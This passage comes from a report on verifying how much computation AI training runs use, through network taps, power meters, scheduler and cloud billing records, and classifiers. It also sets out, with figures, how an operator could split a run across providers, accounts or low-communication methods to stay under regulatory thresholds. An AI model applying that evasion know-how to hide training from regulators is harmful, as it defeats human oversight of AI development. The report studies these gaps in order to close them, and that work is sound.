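LLMPrism identified 19 jobs on a training cluster of 2,880 chips from one minute of records, and Jiang and colleagues confirmed the jobs with the users who ran them. They then tested the system on five jobs of 1,024 chips each whose configurations they knew. From one minute of records, it classified 96% of the pairs correctly without the final check and 100% with it. For another 1,024-chip job, they compared the timeline with logs and profiler readings from the chips and found an error of at most 0.3%.

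LLMPrism is designed to diagnose faults. For example, it found a set of switches whose average speed had dropped from the usual 100 to 180 gigabits per second to between 30 and 60. The users had no reason to disguise their jobs, and the test cluster was for training. The results are therefore strong evidence that a network operator can map conventional training when nobody interferes, but they don't include an error rate for telling training from serving.

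A verifier could use the same records to estimate how many parameters the model has. If each copy sends 276 GB per step, the gradients fill about 140 GB, which means 70 billion parameters with 16-bit numbers or 35 billion with 32-bit numbers. The verifier cannot tell from the gradient traffic how many tokens the step processed, which it needs to know to calculate the FLOP, because a batch twice as large produces gradients of the same size. If the run uses pipeline parallelism and the verifier knows how many numbers represent each token, it could work out the number of tokens from the size of the pipeline messages, which grow with it.

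### Taps on the links

Flow records come from the operator's own switches. A verifier who does not trust those records could install network taps, which copy or sample the data on a link. Baker and colleagues compare two places to put the taps.

A tap beside the chip, on its connection to memory or on NVLink, would capture nearly everything that enters or leaves the chip, including the tensor-parallel traffic that switches never carry. These connections run at terabytes per second, NVLink is proprietary, and manufacturers package the memory together with the chip, so adding a tap would require redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the hardware.

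A server-level tap could sit on the network card, an InfiniBand cable or a switch. Data arrives there at about 100 GB per second, the specifications are more open, and technicians can replace the parts. But the tap misses data that stays inside the server.

Neither kind of tap could store all the traffic. At 100 GB per second, a one-terabyte drive fills in ten seconds, and 90 days of traffic at that rate would be about 780,000 terabytes per tap. Baker and colleagues therefore expect taps to keep random samples, process the data as it passes, or both. A random millionth of the 90 days of traffic would fit on one drive. As with snapshots of the weights, the operator must not be able to predict when samples are taken.

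In Baker and colleagues' sketch of a protocol, the samples include the kernels that the chips receive as well as the data. Chips that both sides trust rerun some of these kernels to confirm that they do what the operator says. The verifier then has to establish that the cluster ran the declared code and nothing else, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. They also suggest a check in which a tap could load random data into most of a cluster's memory and then request it back, which would leave little room for an undeclared model.

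Encryption can also make a tap's samples unreadable. Some chips offer Confidential Computing, a set of security features that can encrypt the data travelling between accelerators. To keep the samples readable, the operator could give the keys to analysis chips that it supervises itself, or leave the feature off in normal operation. Encryption alone does not hide which machines exchange data, how much or when, so an analysis like LLMPrism's could still work.

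Cankaya and colleagues place their tap at the outer boundary of the data centre, just inside the point where the encryption of outside traffic ends. Their device hashes all data that enters or leaves. The operator keeps the data and the verifier receives only the hashes. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that the declared work accounts for it. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one misreported record. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that no secrets leave with the hashes.

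The device exists only as a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could demonstrate it in a few months. The device would make it hard to take the results of undeclared work out of the building, but it would not detect the work itself. To detect the work, they recommend additional taps on the backend network, which would capture the numbers used in the computation.

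### Training that communicates rarely

Everything described so far depends on chips constantly exchanging data, and researchers have spent several years reducing that need. Ansari describes the strongest sceptical position, held by a critic named Mueller, that AI computing is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require total control of distributed infrastructure. Ansari concedes that if training can spread across many places, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

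The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site trains a full copy of the model alone for a number of steps. The sites then exchange the total changes in their weights and use the average to update a common version. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that sites can train alone for up to 500 steps with a small loss of quality. At 500 steps, each copy in the 70-billion-parameter example would send its 276 GB about every 70 minutes instead of every eight seconds.

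Compression reduces the traffic further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections by participants who could join and leave freely. They exchanged updates every 30 steps. The software divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each block therefore took 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 it would need as 32-bit numbers. The software kept the remainder to add to later updates. A complete update came to about 2 GB. Participants uploaded their updates to a commercial cloud storage service and downloaded the others' from there, so they needed no direct connections to each other. A method that groups chips by which ones exchange data would find only links to the storage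 service.

Other designs change the pattern of traffic between sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, lets each group of chips, called a learner, train at its own speed. The learners send parts of their weights in turn to a central synchroniser, which waits for a minimum number of learners and leaves out any that are late. The chips therefore have no common step boundary, which a timing analysis would look for. In *SPICE* (2026), each copy of the model exchanges small parts of its update with several neighbours, without a central point. When bandwidth was scarce, this produced better models than sending larger parts to fewer neighbours.

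Developers have commercial reasons to adopt such methods. In a conventional run, one failed chip can stop all the others. The Google team simulated a cluster of 2.4 million chips and found that a single synchronised group spent 40% of its time on useful work, even if it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Sixteen decoupled learners spent 86% of their time on useful work. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the team also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism.

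### Size of the runs so far

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula, a twentieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Lidin and colleagues describe it as the largest collaborative training run over the internet up to March 2026. The model scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest models of the time.

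Internet runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 and frontier runs about fivefold. Epoch AI calculates that internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if these trends continued, but it doubts that they will, because the organisers would have to gather enormous numbers of chips. For comparison, it cites the protein-simulation project Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, which at its peak could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.

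That would be far behind the frontier but twice the EU's threshold, so a run can trail the leading companies and still fall under the law. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes that a training run on scattered hardware could exceed every existing threshold, even if each site were too small for any proposed monitoring rule. His model relies on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, and he warns that the exact figures become very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

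A large company with several data centres could spread a much bigger training run across them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

### Reinforcement learning with separate fleets

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell where a cluster ends, even when the training itself is conventional. The chips that generate answers do not have to be near those that update the weights, and they can use a version of the model that is a few steps old. In INTELLECT-2, a training run by Prime Intellect, more than 800 nodes generated answers for a model with 32 billion parameters. The nodes received new weights from time to time, about 64 GB each time in 16-bit numbers, and sent back text but exchanged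 no gradients.

Epoch AI reports that the generating nodes used four times as much computation as the training nodes. If a rule counts generation as part of training, a verifier who included only the chips that exchange gradients in the cluster would therefore miss four fifths of the computation.

### Replies to the objection

Low-communication methods reduce traffic between sites much more than traffic within them. Each participant in Covenant-72B had at least eight chips that shared one copy of the model and exchanged data constantly, and each of Google's learners is a conventional cluster. Network measurements can therefore still show which chips work together at each site, but not which sites work together.

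A tap at the boundary of each site the verifier knows about could supply part of the evidence. An operator that sends weight updates to another data centre, however rarely, would have to produce the data behind the hashes and explain it. Without such taps, the verifier has to rely on the addresses and volume of the traffic. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says that detecting a divided run this way is possible, but difficult unless cloud providers share information. It notes that the sites in INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

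Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose limiting the traffic instead of interpreting it. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow connection to everything else, which can carry the tokens of a served model but not gradients. Compression has made such a limit much less effective. At the rates that Cankaya and colleagues assume, 128 chips need about 51 megabytes per second to serve users. A connection that fast could carry an update of the size used in Covenant-72B in about 40 seconds. A workable limit would have to be much tighter, which might be possible if, for example, the extra data sent with each token were removed. Rahman considers bandwidth caps likely to be ineffective.

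Undeclared sites are even harder to monitor. Internet providers could look for suspicious transfers, but most traffic is encrypted, and Rahman thinks evaders have the advantage. He puts more trust in chip registers, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. Distributed training makes a register more useful in one respect, because it is less efficient and so needs more chips for the same result. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computation. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips.

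Governments could also restrict what an unmonitored site may contain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Rahman would add a limit on total memory, because in the simplest form of DiLoCo each site has to hold a whole copy of the model, so limiting memory limits the model's size. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that a memory limit might be enough. If it were not, governments could lower the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, but monitoring would become harder and more intrusive because they would have to track many more owners of small numbers of chips.

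## Measuring the electricity supply: energy and its variation over time

Sites that train one model together may exchange data only once an hour, but every operation at every site still uses electricity. A verifier can install its own meter on the supply and send the readings straight to its own computers, without relying on the operator's chips or software.

Baker and colleagues expect that technicians could add power sensors to existing data centres without replacing the chips. As in their scheme for network taps, the verifier reruns samples of the declared work on trusted chips. It then uses power readings to estimate the total computation at the site and checks that the declared work adds up to that total. The estimate requires a way to predict how much power a workload should draw on a particular cluster. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with designing suitable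 sensors and tamper-proof enclosures for the servers.

### Energy per operation

A chip contains billions of transistors, which work as tiny switches. Whenever a circuit switches, it stores or releases a small electric charge, and this costs energy. The standard formula for a chip's power is

P = αCV²f + P_static.

Here C is the capacitance of the chip's circuits (the charge they hold per volt), V is the supply voltage, f is the clock speed, and α is the share of the capacitance that switches in each cycle. Static power comes from current that leaks through the transistors even when nothing switches.

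*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* rewrites the formula in terms of operations. If the chip completes n operations per cycle, its operation rate F is n × f, and

P = r × F + P₀, where r = αCV²/n.

The energy per operation is r, and P₀ is the overhead, which includes static power, cooling and other equipment. At a fixed voltage, r does not depend on clock speed, because a chip at half the clock speed draws half the switching power but takes twice as long to do the same work. In practice, chips lower their voltage along with the clock speed, which saves energy. Since r is proportional to the square of the voltage, lowering the voltage by 10% reduces r by 19%.

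A meter measures only the total power, P. The same reading could come from many low-energy operations, a few high-energy ones or a large overhead. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies (zeros cause less switching) and how far the data travels.

Moving data can use about as much power as arithmetic. *TokenJoule* (2026), an energy model for training and inference, puts an A100's energy use at 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each 16-bit matrix operation, 105 for each byte of memory traffic and 64 for each byte sent to another chip. At these rates, tensor cores working at their full 312 teraFLOP/s use about 218 watts. Memory running at its full 2.04 terabytes per second uses about 214 watts, even if the chip does hardly any arithmetic.

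*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) tested how closely power follows arithmetic in almost 3,000 single-chip training runs across six chip types. Fitting a separate straight line for each combination of chip, number format and batch size predicted power from utilisation with an average error of about 1%. Using only one line per chip raised the error to around 10%. The single line failed most clearly when memory speed limited the work. With one text per batch, the A100 achieved 0.4% of its peak arithmetic rate and drew 189 watts. Increasing the batch to 128 texts raised its arithmetic rate 70-fold, to 28.1% of peak, but raised its power only 1.6-fold, to 307 watts.

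A verifier has to work backwards from power to arithmetic, which magnifies errors. Enskat and Wiesner's line for the A100 rises by 4.49 watts for each percentage point of utilisation. A sensor that is 5% off at 307 watts is wrong by about 15 watts, which shifts the estimated utilisation by 3.4 percentage points. Since the chip achieved 28.1% utilisation, the estimate is off by 12%.

### The chip's own sensor

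Modern data-centre GPUs have a power sensor on their circuit board. The supply current passes through a resistor with a known, very low resistance, and a monitoring circuit calculates the current from the voltage across it. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the sensors of more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and compared some of them with an external probe. Nvidia's documentation gives an accuracy of ±5 watts, but in these tests the error was proportional to the power, and in most cases within ±5%. On an H100 drawing its full 700 watts, 5% is 35 watts.

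The sensors also have gaps in time. The A100 updates its reading ten times a second, but each reading covers only the last 25 milliseconds, so the sensor misses 75% of the running time. The H100's "instant" reading has the same gap. When Yang and colleagues ran a load on the A100 that rose and fell every 100 milliseconds, the energy estimates varied by up to 30%, depending on which part of the cycle the sensor sampled. Adding short delays to shift the load relative to the sampling window reduced the variation to below 5%. On the GH200, which combines a GPU with an ordinary processor, the "instant" reading includes the processor as well.

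Over a 90-day run these gaps should matter much less, because the samples fall at different points in the training step. The proportional error remains, but it differs from card to card, so much of it should cancel across 20,000 chips. Yang and colleagues caution that the errors are not guaranteed to cancel.

Newer work supports the use of these sensors for steady loads. Enskat and Wiesner compared two GPU types with external meters and found an almost perfectly linear relationship, with a constant difference that came from the host computer. For short events, *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the chip's running total of energy instead of its power reading, which is a one-second average. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for that total on the A100, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

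### From the supply cable to the building meter

A probe on the supply cable is much faster than the built-in sensor. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) describes one that takes 20,000 readings a second, compared with about ten from Nvidia's sensor, which is fast enough to follow individual kernels. The probe detects the current from its magnetic field. Its parts cost less than €100, and its worst-case error is 5 watts on a cable that carries up to 240 watts. It measures almost no power other than the accelerator's. However, technicians have to install the probe inside the server, and a plug-in card can draw power through its slot and several cables, each of which needs a sensor.

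A server's total power is easier to obtain but less specific. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) used one reading a second from the server's management controller. Subtracting the power used by the GPUs, processors and memory left a remainder that included fans, drives and losses in the power supply.

Meta measures power at every level above this. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with about 83,000 GB200s, a newer Nvidia chip. Each rack holds 36 of them, and they typically account for more than 70% of its power. The rack's power supply measures power every 100 milliseconds and averages the measurements over one second. Meta's software logs this average every few seconds. The readings were consistently higher than those from an oscilloscope on the same rack. They were also higher than those from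 meters on the distribution panels, which are more accurate but measure several racks together. Meta found that the 70th percentile of each minute's rack readings came closest to the panel meters' readings.

A meter for the whole building also measures the power used by network switches, storage and cooling. At Meta's site, the network that connects the accelerators uses 8 to 9% of the power. Cooling uses more power in summer, and at times it used more than Meta had planned for. A utility's billing meter typically records one total every 15 to 60 minutes, which is enough to calculate energy use but too infrequent to show individual training steps.

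Combining thousands of chips does not necessarily smooth the load. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes equipment to flatten power swings, explains that all racks follow nearly the same pattern in synchronous training, so the building's load is one rack's load multiplied by the number of racks. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), an H100 draws 700 watts at full load and about 100 when idle, so its draw from the grid swings by 667 watts once supply losses are included. For 20,000 chips in step, the swing could reach 13 megawatts (MW). A one-second average would erase a cycle that lasts exactly one second, so a verifier trying to detect the rhythm of training iterations needs a faster meter.

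### The example run in megawatts

To convert chips into megawatts, a verifier needs an all-in figure that includes each chip's share of the servers, network and cooling. Ardestani and colleagues calculate that 150 MW for computing equipment is enough for 108,000 H100s, or 1.39 kilowatts per chip. Meta's plans for its newer cluster add 0.3 MW for cooling and other mechanical systems to every 2.7 MW of computing equipment. With the same addition, an H100 needs about 1.54 kilowatts, more than twice what the chip itself draws. The example cluster would need

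20,000 × 1.54 kW ≈ 31 MW,

and over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, it would use about 67 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

Planning figures allow for peaks, so the real average would probably be lower. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rounder figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100s, which gives 20 MW and 43 GWh for the example.

Dividing the two totals by the run's 6.2 × 10^25 operations gives 3.9 and 2.5 picojoules per operation. The 8-bit version of the run has twice as many operations, but the meter could show about the same total for it, because chips in heavy training tend to work near their power limit in either format. The energy total would therefore not show whether the run had passed 10^26 FLOP. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* concludes that power readings alone limit hidden computation only weakly.

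### Estimating the number of chips

Power measurements are more useful for setting an upper limit on how many chips can be running. A site that draws 31 MW cannot be running more than about 44,000 H100s at their full 700 watts, even if all its electricity goes to the chips. Accounting for the site's other electricity use reduces the estimate to 20,000. The capacity of the supply also sets a limit, even without a meter. A site with a 10 MW connection could not run the example's 20,000 chips at full power, since the chips alone would need 14 MW.

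The same electricity supply can run more chips if the operator limits each chip's power. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) tested H100s at limits from 700 watts down to 200. At 200 watts, 31 MW would be enough for 155,000 chips with nothing else connected. If the servers, network and cooling still used 0.84 kilowatts per chip, it would be enough for about 30,000. A lower limit slows the chip, but the loss can be small. Ardestani and colleagues projected that reducing a GB200's limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would cut its power by 17% and its performance by 5%.

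Mixed chip generations make the estimate less certain. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) lists rated powers of 1,000 watts for Nvidia's B200 and 1,100 for the B300, compared with the H100's 700. Ardestani and colleagues' comparison shows what this means for a whole site:

| Chips on a 150 MW site | Power limit per chip | Number of chips | Total performance (H100 site = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
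| H100 | 700 W | 108,000 | 1 |
| GB200 | 960 W | 86,000 | 1.9 |
| GB200 | 1,200 W | 74,000 | 1.7 |

A verifier that mistook the 86,000 GB200s for H100s would overestimate the number of chips by about a quarter and underestimate their performance by almost half. The verifier therefore needs an inventory of the chips as well as an electricity meter.

Other loads add to the uncertainty. Every megawatt an operator wrongly attributes to ordinary servers or refrigeration could be powering about 650 H100s. Outside known data centres, a large, steady load is not distinctive, because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, refrigerated buildings and some factories draw power in the same flat pattern. The United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mining sites, with an estimated capacity of 10,275 MW.

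Even a loose upper limit can help a verifier who also has records of the chips' work. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier confirms as many entries as possible. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A power meter could provide an independent check on the total. The example run takes 1.8 million chip-days, so a 5% error in the estimated number of chips would leave 90,000 chip-days in doubt. At the example's working rate, that would be enough for 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold.

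Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell from power readings what kind of work the chips are doing if a well-resourced state wanted to hide it. They think it would be more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then record examples of known workloads for comparison.

### Heat, sound and radio emissions

Chips also give off heat, noise and electromagnetic radiation, which a verifier could record without connecting anything to the supply. The best evidence concerns magnetic fields. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* cites 2022 work by Maia and colleagues showing that an observer can recover a neural network's architecture from the magnetic field of the GPU running it, at least when nobody tries to prevent this.

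An antenna beside the rack might also pick up the clock speed, since a circuit radiates at its switching frequency. The verifier could then look up the matching voltage, which would remove one of the unknowns in the energy per operation. The paper suggests this as future work and also mentions microphones and thermal cameras, but it reports no results for any of the three.

Heat is more useful for finding undeclared sites, because large data centres need cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers, which only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have. The example cluster is twice the size of a 10,000-chip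 cluster and would probably be recognisable unless the operator disguised it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

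## Using job records: what schedulers and cloud providers already know

A cloud provider knows exactly how many chips its customers have rented, because it charges for them, whereas power meters and satellite images give only a rough idea of how many chips a site is running. Heim and colleagues base their case for oversight through providers on this knowledge. To bill accurately and keep the equipment working, providers already record who the customer is, which chips it rents and for how many hours, how the network connects them, and roughly how heavily the customer uses them. Governments could therefore start checking developers' reports without waiting for new chips, taps or sensors.

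Heim and colleagues relied on the privacy policies of six providers, large and small, and on six interviews with providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They consider it "highly difficult or impossible" for a customer to falsify the number of chips or hours, because the provider allocates the machines. A customer can fake a name or address more easily. Ansari rates provider records as "currently deployable", the most mature of his four grades.

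Providers have few duties to pass these records on. Executive Order 14110 told the US Commerce Department to make providers report foreign customers who trained very large models. The department proposed rules in January 2024, but the order ended a year later. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in June that US cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share such information with the government. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers use over the internet. If the bill passed and the Commerce Department issued regulations, providers would have to check that buyers and end users were unrestricted or had a licence, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

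### What a scheduler records

A scheduler keeps a queue of jobs and assigns each one to free chips. When submitting a job, the user specifies how many chips it needs, for how long, and which program to run. The scheduler finds suitable servers, starts the program and releases the chips when it ends.

Slurm, a scheduler common on supercomputers and AI clusters, keeps an accounting record of every job in a log file or database, according to SchedMD's *sacct* manual. The version of the manual from LLNL, a US national laboratory, lists fields for the account, user, servers, start and end times, job name and a comment. The Debian version also lists the resources allocated to the job, which can include accelerators. On Kubernetes, the other common system for managing clusters, a request to run a job also names a container image, a package containing the program and the software it needs.

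If the example run of 20,000 chips were a single job, its record might contain the following:

| Field | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips allocated | 20,000 | The scheduler's own action |
| Servers | Names of 2,500 servers | The scheduler's own action |
| Start and end | 90 days apart | The scheduler's clock |
| Account and user | A project and a login | The scheduler checks the login, but not who is behind it |
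| Image | "pytorch-prod" | The user's choice |
| Job name and comment | "model-test" | Free text from the user |

The first three entries are facts about the allocation, because the scheduler could not have run the job without assigning those servers for that time. The user supplied the last two, and the scheduler works equally well whether they are accurate, careless or false.

The list of servers also shows which chips worked together, information that LLMPrism had to reconstruct from network traffic. The list only shows this if each run is a single job. A long run usually leaves several records because engineers restart it after failures, and reinforcement learning may use separate jobs to generate answers and update weights.

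The cloud provider may not have these job records. Customers who rent basic infrastructure decide where their own jobs run, according to *Cloud abstractions for AI workloads* (2025). The provider's bill might show 20,000 chips rented for 90 days, while the list of jobs is in the customer's own copy of Slurm. Some customers rent "bare metal", meaning servers without any of the provider's software. Heim and colleagues note that the provider then still controls the network but has difficulty collecting readings from the chips.

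### How a job gets the label "train"

Some platforms appear to record the workload type directly. Run:ai, Nvidia's platform for sharing GPUs among teams, sorts jobs into "build", "train" and "deploy", and administrators see the totals on a dashboard.

The category depends on the template the user submits. In Nvidia's *Monitor Workloads by Category*, a "PyTorchJob" counts as "train", a "Notebook" as "build" and a "Deployment" as "deploy". PyTorch is a software library that can run finished models as well as train them, so a PyTorchJob that only runs a finished model would still count as training. A Deployment is a general Kubernetes template for programs that run continuously, and such a program could train a model. Administrators can also assign a template to a different category with a single request to the software.

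The categories can be badly wrong even when nobody intends to mislead. A company can run Slurm inside Run:ai, which puts the whole group of Slurm servers under "deploy" by default, according to Nvidia's *Supported Workload Types*. Run:ai does not manage the individual Slurm jobs. If the example cluster worked this way, the dashboard would show 20,000 chips in "deploy" for 90 days while they trained a model. The category also sets a job's default priority, which is low for "train" and very high for "deploy". Run:ai can interrupt a "train" job to make room for others, but not a "deploy" job, so a user in a hurry has a reason to submit training under a "deploy" template.

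Job labels are still useful because a project account or job name can indicate what the work was for. The EU's count depends on this purpose, which measurements of power or network traffic cannot identify. A verifier has to treat the labels as part of the operator's declaration and look for other evidence to support them.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

The example run uses 20,000 × 90 × 24 = 43.2 million chip-hours, which correspond to the ceiling of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP calculated earlier. The ceiling holds even if some of the rented chips were idle.

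An estimate of what the chips actually did requires a number format and a utilisation, neither of which is on the bill:

| Number format | Utilisation | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 30% | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| 16-bit | 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 16-bit | 50% | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit | 30% | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit | 40% | 1.2 × 10^26 |

All of these are well above the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the chips all worked on one model with 16-bit numbers, the run could have stayed under that threshold only with utilisation below 6.5%. We can't tell from the records whether the run passed 10^26.

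Published estimates vary for the same reason. Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Assuming a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s per chip, the same run would need about 38,000 H100s.

Billing records are most reliable for ruling out that a customer reached a given compute threshold. A customer who used fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours, or about 650 chips for 90 days, cannot have reached 10^25 FLOP on those chips, even running them at their peak 8-bit speed. For 10^26 FLOP, the limit is 14 million hours, or about 6,500 chips for 90 days. The provider can check this without access to the customer's code or data. Ansari describes a similar proposal by Egan and Heim, in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold.

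### The MIT Supercloud experiments

A provider would want to know whether customers above these limits were using the chips to train a model. The accuracy figure that governance papers cite most often comes from a university cluster in 2022.

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released monitoring data from an MIT cluster whose GPU section had 224 servers with two Nvidia V100s each. The data included 3,430 labelled jobs, which the researchers ran themselves using 26 variants of well-known neural networks from ten model families. The full dataset contained the scheduler's log, but the classifiers used seven readings from the chips, such as utilisation, memory in use, temperature and power.

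One classifier identified the right variant 93% of the time from about a minute of readings in the middle of a job, and 82% of the time from the first minute. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs look alike at the start because they are all loading and preparing data.

Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, used readings from the whole job instead of one minute. They divided each series into 100 or 1,000 windows and calculated the average and spread of each window. With these summaries, their best classifiers were more than 95% accurate.

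Heim and colleagues cite this result but give three reasons why a commercial provider might do worse. The original researchers mostly created the labelled jobs themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than in real use. The experiments also covered only a few hardware configurations and sizes. Finally, an error rate of 5% may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. At that rate, a provider with 1,000 large jobs a year would misclassify about 50 of them.

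Every labelled job in the data was a training job, so the experiments tested whether a classifier could tell one kind of model from another. Ansari cites the 95% as accuracy in identifying AI training, which the experiments could not measure. About 42% of the jobs trained a single family of image models, U-Net, and only about a tenth trained language models. The test may also have been too easy. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 series, which Weiss and colleagues split at random into training and test sets. Readings from two GPUs in the same job could therefore end up in different sets.

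Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, say that the available public datasets, including MIT's and one from Google, still do not represent frontier training. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers collect labelled examples from the few configurations they sell that could train a frontier model. Providers could then ask customers what they are running, check the answers automatically and follow up on doubtful cases. Classifiers built on chip telemetry have since improved, but providers can use them only where they have access to the readings.

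### Dividing a run among providers

Even a provider with perfect records has data on only its own share of a run. Suppose the operator of the example run wants every provider's record to stay below 10^25 FLOP. It could use seven providers in turn, training on 20,000 chips at each for 13 days and then moving the saved weights to the next. Or it could rent about 2,860 chips from each of the seven for the full 90 days and combine the results with a low-communication method. Either way, no provider would record more than about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

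A run divided among accounts at a single provider is easier to discover than one divided among several providers, because the provider can see all its own equipment. Heim and colleagues expect that an operator would have trouble finding enough providers to divide a run among. If the threshold is just above the largest existing models and the next generation needs ten times as much computation, an operator would have to use more than ten providers, and few can supply clusters of that size. But a run only slightly above the threshold would need fewer providers, and two would be enough to hide a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP from the EU's rule.

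Seferis and Fist argue that regulators could detect such runs if providers pooled their records. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that each verifies its customers' identities, and that all report large workloads to one another or to a central body, using customer codes in place of names. Their method has four steps:

1. Each provider asks what a workload is for. If the customer does not declare training, the provider compares the total operations, the operations per second and the bandwidth between servers with set limits. A workload that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds any of them as potentially training.
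2. The regulator adds up a customer's flagged workloads that ran one after another.
3. It also adds up those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. It inspects the customer if a sum passes the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to reach the threshold within about three years.

Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 operations for the total in the first step, a hundredth of 10^26, so that small pieces of a large run are not overlooked. They also argue that disguises can only add activity. An operator can generate fake internet traffic to make training resemble a public service, but this does not reduce the number of operations training needs.

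The speed limit is particularly effective against runs that move from provider to provider. At the example's working rate, the limit is about 270 H100s, which would reach 10^25 FLOP in three years. The first provider would see 20,000 chips and could flag the customer on the first day, long before the total neared the threshold. If the run were split, a share of 2,860 chips would still be far over the limit. To keep every share under it, the operator would need about 75 accounts that nobody linked.

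A limit this low would also flag many legitimate customers, since any sizeable inference service uses more than 270 chips. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect only a few companies to be large enough to attract attention. That expectation is more plausible for a threshold of 10^26, where the speed limit would be about 2,700 H100s.

The method adds up each customer's workloads, so it also depends on knowing which accounts belong to the same customer. Scher and Thiergart recommend assuming that all of a cloud provider's customers might be working for a single actor. Heim and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which sometimes commission intelligence reports on high-risk clients to find out who ultimately controls them. They think this would be manageable because few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

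Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails when the separate parts of a run exchange almost no data. They considered methods that cut the traffic 500-fold and argued that even a 1,000-fold cut would leave large transfers at regular intervals. Covenant-72B has since gone further, using infrequent, compressed updates that totalled about 4,400 times less data than full updates at every step. Its clusters also exchanged these updates through a storage service, which left no direct traffic between them for a provider to find. Providers meter the data leaving their buildings, but a 2 GB update is an ordinary upload for a cloud customer. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that low-communication methods make developers more likely to split up their runs.

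Seferis and Fist reason through these scenarios but do not test the method on real provider records. Their conclusion depends on each provider recognising its own share as possible training, and the MIT experiments do not show how often a provider would do so.

### Companies with their own data centres

Oversight through cloud providers depends on the provider and the developer being different companies. Many large developers run their own data centres, as Meta does with its site of 83,000 GB200s. They have schedulers and detailed job records, but no outside party bills them or keeps a second copy of the records. Ansari names on-premises computing and the lack of totals across providers as the two main gaps in provider records.

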